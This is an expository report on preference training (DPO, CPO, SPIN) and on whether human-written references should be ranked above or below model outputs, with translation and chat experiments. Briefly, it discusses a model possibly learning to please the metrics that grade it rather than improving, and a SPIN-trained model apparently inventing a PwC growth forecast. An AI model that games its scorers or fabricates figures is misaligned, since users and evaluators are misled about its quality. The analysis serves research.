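# Preference training that ranks model outputs above human-written references

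## How preference training decides which text wins

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. This stage comes late, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers. In the standard method, a model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. Some pipelines include a human-written text in the pair, and the label then determines whether training shifts the model towards human writing or away from it.

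Papers in this field use "reference" in two senses, sometimes within one paragraph. A human reference is a text that a person wrote as the answer to a prompt, such as a translation, a summary or a doctor's reply. A "reference model" is a frozen copy of the language model, which developers keep to measure how far the model has moved during training. From here on, this report calls the frozen copy the *starting model* and uses "reference" only for human text.

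### Imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and a human reference $y$, the model assigns $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

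which amounts to making the references as probable as possible. As Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, point out, this loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution of answers equals the distribution in the data. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the same fact in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. SFT minimises the divergence from the writers to the model, and in that direction leaving out something the writers do costs more than adding something they don't. The model ends up covering all their habits, good and bad.

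A model that imitates people perfectly is exactly as good as they are. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but a faithful imitator would also assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Comparisons between answers can mark one as bad, which the SFT loss cannot do. They also often take less work to collect, since telling a good answer from a poor one is easier than writing a good one.

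### One prompt, three answers

*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (Tsai and Chen, 2025) includes a question from a patient whose eardrum ruptured seven years ago and healed with a lot of scarring. The patient wants to know why it still hurts. The doctor's 29-word reply (H) explains that an eardrum heals the way cut skin does. A language model's reply (A) opens with sympathy, attributes the discomfort to scar tissue, suggests having the ear checked again and advises against loud noise. A third reply (B), invented here as the output of another model, says that scarring can dull hearing but seldom explains pain, so a doctor should examine the ear again.

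Three answers allow three pairs (H against A, H against B, A against B), and each pair needs a label, which a person can supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the model's image-understanding part, annotators compared two model outputs on a seven-level scale and could correct errors in the one they chose, so some "model" answers there are partly human. A reward model, a network trained on earlier comparisons to score any answer, can also label pairs, without people. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample several answers to a prompt, often five, then take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

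A metric or an automatic check can also label pairs. In mathematics, the correct answer beats the incorrect one. For open-ended text, the choice of metric strongly affects how H ranks. BLEU, a common translation metric, counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a human reference. If H is that reference, it gets a perfect score by construction and can never lose. A fair comparison of human and machine text needs a *reference-free* judge, which scores an answer without seeing a human reference or a known correct answer.

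That judge is often itself a language model, called a *model judge*, prompted to score answers or pick between them. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, gpt-oss-120b rated answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, using criteria that included usefulness, correctness, depth and creativity. The developers paired the top-scoring answers with the bottom-scoring ones and discarded any pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, to stop the model being trained from learning that longer is better. That filter would almost certainly discard H against A, because A is 83 words long.

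Small changes in how a comparison is set up change a model judge's verdicts. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from two differently trained models. Under a simple prompt, it picked the DPO-trained model's summaries 47% of the time and preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the human raters' 58%. The order of presentation also matters, so *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) shuffles it when building training data for judges.

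A preference label is relative, whoever supplies it. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Nathan Lambert stresses that a chosen answer need not be correct; it only has to be preferred to the alternative shown. If A beats H in the eardrum case, we still don't know whether A is medically sound.

### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn wins and losses into something trainable is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

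$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in scores counts. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to minimise $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

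The formula assumes that one scale fits everybody, which can fail even when each labeller is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, adapted here to the eardrum answers, one person ranks the answers B, A, H, another ranks them H, B, A, and a third ranks them A, H, B. Two out of three then prefer A to H, two prefer H to B, and two prefer B to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences, because each answer would have to score higher than one that outranks it.

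Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model generates answers, and training raises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The best solution satisfies $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

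### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They turned the solution above around, so that the reward becomes $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels. Write $d(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio that remains, so that $d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the language model itself:

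$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(d(y_c)-d(y_r)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

When A is chosen and H is rejected, $d(y_c)$ measures how much more likely A has become since training began, and $d(y_r)$ measures the same for H. The margin is the difference, $d(y_c) - d(y_r)$. Multiplying the margin by $\beta$ and applying $\sigma$ gives the model's implied probability that A beats H. The loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1.

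Before training, the model is identical to the starting model, so the margin is zero, the implied probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of H by 10. The margin is then 12, and with $\beta=0.1$ the implied probability is 77% and the loss falls to 0.26. If A instead drops by 3 and H by 15, the margin and loss are the same, although the model has become *less* likely to write the chosen answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that pushing down the rejected answer can be enough to minimise the loss. According to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this happens in practice, with both probabilities falling and the rejected one falling further. The lost probability must go to other answers, possibly ones that appear in neither column of the data.

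Models often assign low probability to human text, since people don't write the way models do. DPO corrects for this by dividing the probability the trained model gives each text by the probability the starting model gave it. The human text H therefore loses because a person or a rule labeled it as rejected, not because the starting model found it improbable.

### Four places for the human text

What a rule of that kind teaches follows from the loss. Suppose that, for each prompt, a pipeline draws chosen answers from one distribution, $p_c$, and rejected answers independently from another, $p_r$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the DPO loss is lowest at

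$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Preference training amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen texts from the rejected ones. If one set is all human-written and the other all machine-written, these differences include length, tone and punctuation, whether or not anyone meant to teach them.

A team with demonstrations but no comparisons can make human text win every time by labelling each human reference as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, as Chen and colleagues do over repeated rounds in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). This treats any difference between the model's answer and the human text as a fault. Zeng and colleagues call the rule reasonable provided that the demonstrations are of high quality. It can also fail when the human text is very improbable under the model. *Index SLM Technical Report*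 (2026) describes an attempt to use human-written refusals of unsafe requests as chosen answers. The model assigned these refusals such low probability that training towards them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget earlier skills. The developers switched to refusals that the model had written itself.

The human text can also lose every time, as it did with the eardrum doctor. Tsai and Chen had a language model rewrite about 50,000 online consultations so that the patient sounded afraid, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful and the doctor sounded soothing. They then labelled every rewritten reply as chosen and every original as rejected, without comparing the two case by case, because doctors online answer briefly and without warmth. This approach assumes that models now write better than the human references in a dataset, at least in the respect the developer cares about,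 so the human text is useful as a contrast. The small model they trained this way scored higher for empathy and comfort, though the scorer was another language model and no patient took part. Its word overlap with the doctors' own replies also rose, from 12.8 to 23.8 on a BLEU scale, presumably because the rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the original information. Plain SFT on the rewrites reached 27.3.

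A judge can also decide the winner of each pair. *InPars+* (2025) summarises one such method from machine translation, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), in which a reference-free metric ranks a human translation, one from a stronger model and one from the model being trained. Its supporters hold that the better text should rank first, whoever wrote it. Human text sometimes wins such comparisons. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate their finished model, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, but 36% of the time for news articles, which the model had not trained on.

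Preference pairs now most commonly contain no human-written answer. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO consist of model outputs ranked by a strong model. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a very small one in the same family. Self-rewarding training goes furthest, with one model writing the answers, scoring them and learning from its own scores. The rationale is that a capable model can generate and judge its own training material, so human references are no longer needed. Another argument, a practical one, is that a model learns more from comparing answers when they resemble what it would write anyway.

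Sceptics distrust the model that does the judging. Lambert notes that GPT-4 and similar models are known to favour long answers and answers resembling their own, which makes text from such models slightly more likely to be chosen. If that bias is large, human text loses because a model is the judge, and the ranking is a poor measure of quality. Using human judges would remove that bias but would not necessarily bring the trained model closer to human writing. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that preference training can make a model's answers less human-like even when people write and choose all the answers, because what people like to receive from an AI differs from what they would write themselves.

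## The case for ranking the better text first, whoever wrote it

Imitating human references limits how good a model can get. This hardly matters for a weak model, but a strong one will sometimes write a better answer than the reference, and SFT will still push it towards the worse text. Ranking the better text first would avoid that, but only if references are worse than model outputs often enough to matter and the judge can tell when they are.

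Machine translation was a natural place to try ranking the better text first, since the field has both many human references and quality metrics that don't need them. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) gave the clearest early version of the argument in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started from ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Llama 2. ALMA had already had supervised fine-tuning on high-quality human translations and had little to gain from more of it.

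### Scoring three translations of each sentence

The human references came from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that exists in about 200 languages. Xu and colleagues took 2,009 sentences in each of ten directions, from English into German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, and back. ALMA and GPT-4 each translated every sentence. Two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored both translations and the reference. Both metrics are neural networks with about 10 billion parameters that can estimate quality from the source sentence and the translation alone. The version with the highest average score became the chosen answer, the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, and the middle one was not used.

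The table shows the share of sentences on which each model's translation scored higher on the metrics than the human reference, averaged over the five languages.

| Direction and model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Out of English, ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| Out of English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

In translation into English, both models beat the human references more often than not. Their win rates on KIWI-XXL add up to 152%, so the reference must have ranked last of the three on more than half of the sentences. In translation out of English, the references came out ahead, and their average scores were slightly higher than either model's.

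It is harder to say how often human text was the rejected answer. Xu and colleagues report that human references made up between 17% (German) and 27% (Czech) of the preference data, but they don't specify whether they counted chosen answers, rejected answers or both. The figures could mean that human text was seldom chosen or that it was seldom rejected.

### Martelly's fifth council

Xu and colleagues use a sentence from the Chinese-to-English set to show that a reference can be flawed. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." The Chinese text and the translations by GPT-4 and ALMA all give the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. Xu and colleagues consider the reference weaker than the translations because it leaves the full name out.

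In this example, the Chinese "source" must be a translation of the English "reference". All FLORES sentences were first written in English, on sites such as Wikinews, and professional translators put them into the other languages, as *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which covers the collection's first version, any source sentence in another language is therefore a translator's work.

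It also seems to be a mistranslation. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and Reuters' *Haiti's president appoints new electoral council* (2014) describes him naming the council's nine members. *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, counts the January 2015 council as the fourth formed since he took office in 2011. The phrase "Martelly's fifth CEP" puts the count one higher, but it almost certainly means the fifth council of his presidency. In the Chinese version, Martelly has won a place on the council five times. GPT-4's English translation repeats that mistake, and ALMA's introduces another by having the council select him.

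GPT-4's version is the best of the three as a translation of the Chinese sentence, which is the only text a reference-free metric compares them with. But the Chinese sentence is mistaken, and only the human text is right about Haiti. The example still supports Xu and colleagues' general point in the English-to-Chinese direction, where the mistaken Chinese sentence is the reference and a model could well improve on it.

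The same thing happens throughout the into-English data. When a metric compares an English original with its translation, the original loses points for anything the translator added, dropped or changed. The references were human translations only in the out-of-English data, where the models lost more often than they won. This can't fully explain the gap between the directions. Models trained mostly on English also write it better than they write Icelandic. And references still scored below ALMA into English on the test sets of the annual WMT translation competition, by 1.4 points on KIWI-XXL and 1.0 on XCOMET, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on FLORES.

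### The loss and what it gained

The training method itself, CPO, modifies the DPO loss. DPO has to run the starting model alongside the one in training, which doubles the memory and computation. Xu and colleagues replaced the starting model with a uniform one, which gives every text the same probability, so its two terms cancel. They then added the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$L_{\text{CPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big].$$

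They justify the replacement with a proof that the new preference term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant. The proof assumes an ideal starting model that gives each chosen translation a probability of 1. But such a model would give the rejected translation a probability of 0, and the constant contains the logarithm of that probability. The constant is therefore infinite, so the case for CPO rests on its experimental results.

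Because CPO drops the starting model, it also compares raw probabilities, which tend to be low for human text. Suppose the human reference has a log-probability of −60 and the model's own translation −30, with $\beta=0.1$. If the reference is the chosen answer, the implied probability that it is preferred is only 5%, and the preference term pushes strongly to raise it. If the reference is the rejected answer, the implied probability of the correct ranking is already 95%, and the push is about a twentieth as strong. So when human text is improbable to begin with, the preference term pushes much harder on pairs where that text is chosen than on pairs where it is rejected.

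Training took a single pass over the pairs and adjusted 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. Xu and colleagues named the result ALMA-R and tested it on WMT data from 2021 and 2022. They also trained ALMA on the same preference data using other methods.

| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
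| Human reference | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |
| ALMA before training | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 82.42 | 89.05 | 84.74 | 93.53 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Plain DPO made the model slightly worse. Adding the SFT term brought DPO nearly level with CPO, which suggests that DPO had lacked that term and that CPO's removal of the starting model from the loss mostly made training more efficient. For translation into English, SFT alone produced about half of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL and 70% of it on XCOMET, though Xu and colleagues call its benefit marginal. For translation out of English, SFT alone produced none of the gain, so the improvement depended on having a rejected answer to learn from.

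The rejected answer also had to be good. In another run, the team made the rejected answers by damaging the chosen ones, deleting some words at random and swapping neighbours. The KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English was then 83.13, compared with 85.74 when the rejected answers were real translations. Competent human translations are therefore useful even as rejected answers, since their faults are subtler than those of scrambled text. But the experiments don't show how much human text contributed, because Xu and colleagues report no run without the references. They did retrain the model without GPT-4's translations and without ALMA's, and performance fell.

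### Grading with the metrics that chose the pairs

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to pick the winning translations and to evaluate ALMA-R, the model trained on them. High scores could therefore mean that ALMA-R translates better or that it has learned to produce translations that these metrics score highly. Xu and colleagues raise this objection and answer it in several ways.

They rebuilt the preference data with one metric at a time. When they chose the pairs with KIWI-XXL alone, the XCOMET score for translation out of English still rose from 92.76 to 93.97, almost as much as with XCOMET alone (94.09). BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family that includes the other two metrics, rose by about one point in each translation direction. They also argue that scores are hard to inflate without real improvement, because DPO and SFT on the same data mostly failed to raise them.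 That argument is weak, because their own results suggest a simpler reason for DPO's failure, which is that it lacked the SFT term. When they added that term, DPO's scores rose too.

Human ratings are better evidence. Four bilingual speakers each rated translations of 100 Chinese sentences into English, 400 sentences in all, on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced each translation. ALMA-R was a real but modest improvement on the original ALMA. It averaged 5.16 against 4.86, and its translation was better in 37.5% of cases, worse in 22.2% and tied in the rest. But the raters never saw a human reference, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the references ranked below a model's output were actually worse. Separate blind comparisons between models and references address that question.

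The training data in the same work also included a small set of pairs, made from Google Translate and GPT-4 outputs, in which people had picked the winner. Leaving these pairs out made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons, the large number of ties and possible bias in the raters, who sometimes favoured Google where an author thought GPT-4 was better. If the experimenters disagree with the raters, it is not obvious whose idea of "better" the metrics should match.

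Grading a system with a different metric from the one used to tune it offers less protection than it seems to. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for tuning and grading a system with the same or related metrics, and they cite CPO as an example. Several of them helped to build XCOMET. In one experiment, a translation model produced 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence, and a metric from the COMET family selected which one to keep. Scores on XCOMET and other related metrics also rose, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. Neural metrics have similar designs and learn from similar data, so they share blind spots. This includes BLEURT, whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 with COMET's on individual sentences.

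This experiment used metrics to select translations as they were produced, whereas CPO uses them earlier, to choose training data. Pombal and colleagues expect less distortion from the earlier use. When they filtered ordinary training data with a metric, the model improved on most other metrics too, usually including BLEU. CPO's results for translation out of English look more like those of the selection experiment, with neural scores up and BLEU down from 31.9 to 27.0. Xu and colleagues see this fall as a reason to stop using BLEU, because it gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference. That complaint is fair, but it also means that BLEU can't show whether ALMA-R's new wording is better or just closer to what the metrics reward.

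Professional linguists did not rate ALMA-R as highly as automatic metrics had. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, asked one linguist per language pair to rate five systems' translations of 200 sentences from 0 to 100. From English to German, the systems were too close to separate. From Chinese to English, ALMA-R came last with 66.0, against 79.1 for GPT-4 and 79.9 for Google Translate. On XCOMET, ALMA-R's average score for translation into English was within a point of GPT-4's. One linguist's ratings are weak evidence for a ranking, and up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences were defective. Even so, a 13-point gap is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' claim that ALMA-R matches or exceeds GPT-4.

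The linguists' ratings also show how well metrics can rank translations that are all good. The best reference-free combination that Agrawal and colleagues tested, an average of two sizes of XCOMET, had a rank correlation with the linguists of 0.33 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. It picked a translation that the linguist had ranked first or joint first in just under half of the cases. For Chinese, always picking Google Translate would have done better, because its version was among the linguist's favourites for 114 of the 200 sentences. These metrics are weakest when the human reference and the machine translation are both decent, which is when ranking by quality depends most on the judge.

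### Rejecting, dropping or replacing a weak reference

Other translation work has ranked human text on narrower grounds than overall quality. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from leaving things out or making things up. They took the human translations used to train ALMA, had ChatGPT and DeepL translate the same sentences, and ran a program that links each source word to its counterpart in the translation. For each sentence, they chose the version that covered the largest share of source words and rejected the one that covered the smallest. They discarded pairs whose coverage differed by less than five points. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and a significant portion of the human ones were rejected.

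Wu and colleagues take this as further support for the view that human translations can be poor. The support is limited because coverage scores are higher for translations that stay close to the source. A translator who condenses a clumsy sentence or replaces an idiom with a natural equivalent scores lower than a program that translates word by word. Part of the data also came from FLORES, so some of the rejected "translations" were English originals like the Martelly sentence. The trained model omitted and invented less in the team's tests, but its overall results were mixed, with BLEU up slightly and COMET down.

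Preference data can also be built without human references. Agrawal and colleagues collected web text published after July 2022, which had no human translations, and had up to six systems translate each passage. They then used XCOMET to pick the best and worst versions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with CPO raised its XCOMET score for translation out of English from 85.3 to 86.4. Its overlap with human references, measured by shared character sequences, also rose slightly. ALMA-R's BLEU fell, and this contrast suggests that rejecting human references pulled ALMA-R away from human wording, although the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

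Researchers still use human references to check results. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) covers systems that generate many translations and keep the one a reference-free metric scores highest. To avoid metric interference, the researchers used that metric only for selection. They graded the results with five other metrics, all of which compare a translation with a human reference, and had people evaluate the English-to-Japanese output.

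Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, replace weak human texts in the training data. They start with a set of demonstrations, some of them bad, and split it in half. A separate model trains on each half and then answers the prompts in the other half, because a model tends to repeat memorised mistakes on prompts it has already seen. A judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. If the new answer wins, it replaces the demonstration, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the dataset per round. They then train a fresh model on the revised set with SFT. No part of the loss pushes the model away from the human texts that were replaced.

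In most of Ye and colleagues' experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote faulty demonstrations for mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, and another model of the same size judged the comparisons. In this setup, DPO added little or nothing to SFT, while label refinement brought steady gains. The researchers attribute the difference to $\beta$. A low value led DPO to fit the judge's errors, and a high value kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes from the demonstrations.

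They then repeated the test with people, who wrote 1,000 answers and had one to two minutes for each. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a natural forest missing from maps. A worker who was offered the model's answer chose it instead, and it correctly described a machine-learning method that uses many decision trees. In each round, people were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better for a little over 20% of the questions. GPT-4o judged the final models, and refinement again overtook DPO.

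The time limit caused many of these errors, so the 20% figure can't be used to estimate how often careful writers lose to a model. The study also doesn't show that replacing human text works better than rejecting it, because the DPO runs compared only pairs of model answers. The study does show that the judge matters. When Ye and colleagues swapped in new answers without any comparison, the results got worse, even though the models were on average more accurate than their training data.

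Meta's developers also came to rely less on what annotators write from scratch. In their 2023 report on Llama 2, they describe checking 180 examples and finding that the model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so they shifted annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them. For Llama 3, when an annotator had edited the model-written answer they had picked, the developers ranked the edited version first, the unedited one second and the rejected answer last.

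## The case for always ranking human text first

Ranking the better text first requires a judge, and judges are least reliable when both texts are good. Always ranking the human text first removes the need for a judge. On this view, the human references are the target, and anything that lets a reader tell the model's answer from a person's is an error to remove. The model's own answers are useful as a record of its errors. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is the best-known version of this idea.

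### One round of SPIN

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in the SFT dataset.
2. Each human reference becomes a chosen answer, and the model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one.
3. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, with its own frozen copy from the beginning of the round as the starting model.
4. The newly trained model replaces the old one, both as the writer of rejected answers and as the starting model, and the next round begins.

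For the eardrum question, the doctor's 29-word reply would be the chosen answer in every round. The rejected answer in round one might be the 83-word reply, which opens with sympathy and includes advice about loud noise. If training works, the model's answer in round two is shorter and plainer, leaving subtler differences to learn from.

Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between two players, a scorer and a writer. The scorer tries to give human answers higher scores than the model's. The writer tries to produce answers that score well, with a KL penalty that stops it from moving too far in one round. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing realistic images, use a separate network for each role, but SPIN needs only one because of how it defines the score. The writer's task is the RLHF problem from the first section, with the score as the reward and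 the current model, $p_t$, as the starting model. Chen and colleagues give the score the form of DPO's implied reward, $\lambda\log\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_t(y\mid x)\big)$. The best writer is then $p_\theta$ itself, so training the scorer also produces the next writer. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

### Where the rounds lead

Chen and colleagues prove what one round does in the ideal case, in which training reaches the lowest possible loss and the model is flexible enough to represent the solution:

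$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

This is the general DPO solution from the first section, with the references as the source of chosen answers and the starting model as the source of rejected ones. Whatever the model writes less often than the references becomes more likely, and whatever it writes too often becomes less likely. (With the labels reversed, the same formula pushes the model away from human text.)

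A second theorem explains why training stops once the model's answers have the same distribution as the references. The two orderings of any pair are then equally likely, so any margin the model gains on one ordering it loses on the other. Because the loss function is convex, the lost margin raises the loss more than the gained margin lowers it, and the model does best by not changing. When the distributions differ, there is always some value of $\lambda$ for which the model can still improve.

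Chen and colleagues conclude that SPIN naturally converges to the distribution of the references. Their formula supports this only for some values of $\lambda$. Suppose two-thirds of the references decline to give exact figures, while the model declines half the time. With $\lambda=1$, one ideal round takes the model to exactly two-thirds. With $\lambda=5$, it reaches 53%. With $\lambda=0.1$, it reaches 99.9%, and the next round would take it to practically zero. Each ideal round multiplies the gap in log-odds by $1-1/\lambda$, so the gap shrinks only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$ for every round but the last. Presumably the model didn't swing back and forth because two passes over the data at a very low learning rate stopped well short of the ideal solution.

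### Four rounds on UltraChat

The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Zephyr that had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chat dialogues. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which brought the total to 100,000 pairs per round. The table gives the average score over six benchmarks and the individual scores for three of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam knowledge).

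| | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr after SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

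More SFT on the same references made the model slightly worse, while SPIN raised its average by five points and overtook DPO trained on new data ranked by GPT-4. Extra passes within the first round never reached the level of the second, which suggests that fresh samples mattered too. The gains were mostly in mathematics and truthfulness. Exam knowledge didn't improve, which fits a method that changes how a model answers more than what it knows. On MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

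The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes slow training, so the shrinking gains are weak evidence that the model's answers had caught up with the references.

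A bigger problem is that people didn't write the references. Chen and colleagues call the data human-annotated, but they also write that OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues. The experiment therefore trained a small model towards a stronger model's text. It shows that a model can learn more from a fixed target and its own mistakes than from the target alone, but not that human writing is a good target.

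One of their examples, a question about economic growth in the English town of Horsham, also shows that such pairs teach a model to copy a disclaimer before they teach it restraint. The reference says that it has no access to the latest data and suggests looking at local government statistics. After three rounds, the model also opened with a disclaimer about recent data, but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a PwC report, which it had probably made up.

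### When the reference is no better

SPIN has the same ceiling as SFT, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It can also reach that ceiling on individual prompts well before the two distributions match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for some prompts the reference is no better than the model's answer, or is partly worse, which makes the label misleading. SPIN does not limit the size of the reward the model can assign to such a pair. Their variant adds a penalty on the squared reward, which keeps the reward within fixed bounds, and they report consistent improvements over earlier self-play methods.

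Misleading pairs can be counted when the outputs are code. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to turning plain-language requests into spreadsheet formulas. Accuracy levelled off after three or four rounds, at about 87% on one benchmark and 79% on another. By then, 76.1% of the formulas the model generated for its own training matched the reference exactly, and 88.3% gave the right result when run. So roughly 12% were correct but written differently from the reference, and the plain SPIN rule rejects all of these. They make up about half of the formulas that differ from their reference, so about half of the pairs that can affect training would penalise a correct formula.

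### Keeping the rounds stable

SPIN can also get worse with more rounds. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran it on the same Zephyr model with 50,000 UltraChat references and tested the results on ten benchmarks. The average score peaked in the third round and fell in each of the next two.

They blame the shrinking difference between the two texts. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two terms in the loss cancel, leaving a constant, so any model counts as optimal. This happened with spreadsheet formulas, where three-quarters of the pairs were identical. Long chat answers almost never match word for word, though, and Chen and colleagues' proof shows that when only the distributions match, the loss still favours leaving the model unchanged. For long text, noise may be a better explanation. When model answers resemble the references, the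 remaining differences within a pair are mostly accidental, but the loss still pushes the model to widen them.

Wang and colleagues also object that SPIN rewards the wrong quantity. The loss compares each text's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the starting model, but the trained model generates text according to its own probabilities alone. In about half of the samples they examined, the reward and the log-probability ranked the two texts differently. A reference could have the higher reward while the model remained more likely to write its own answer.

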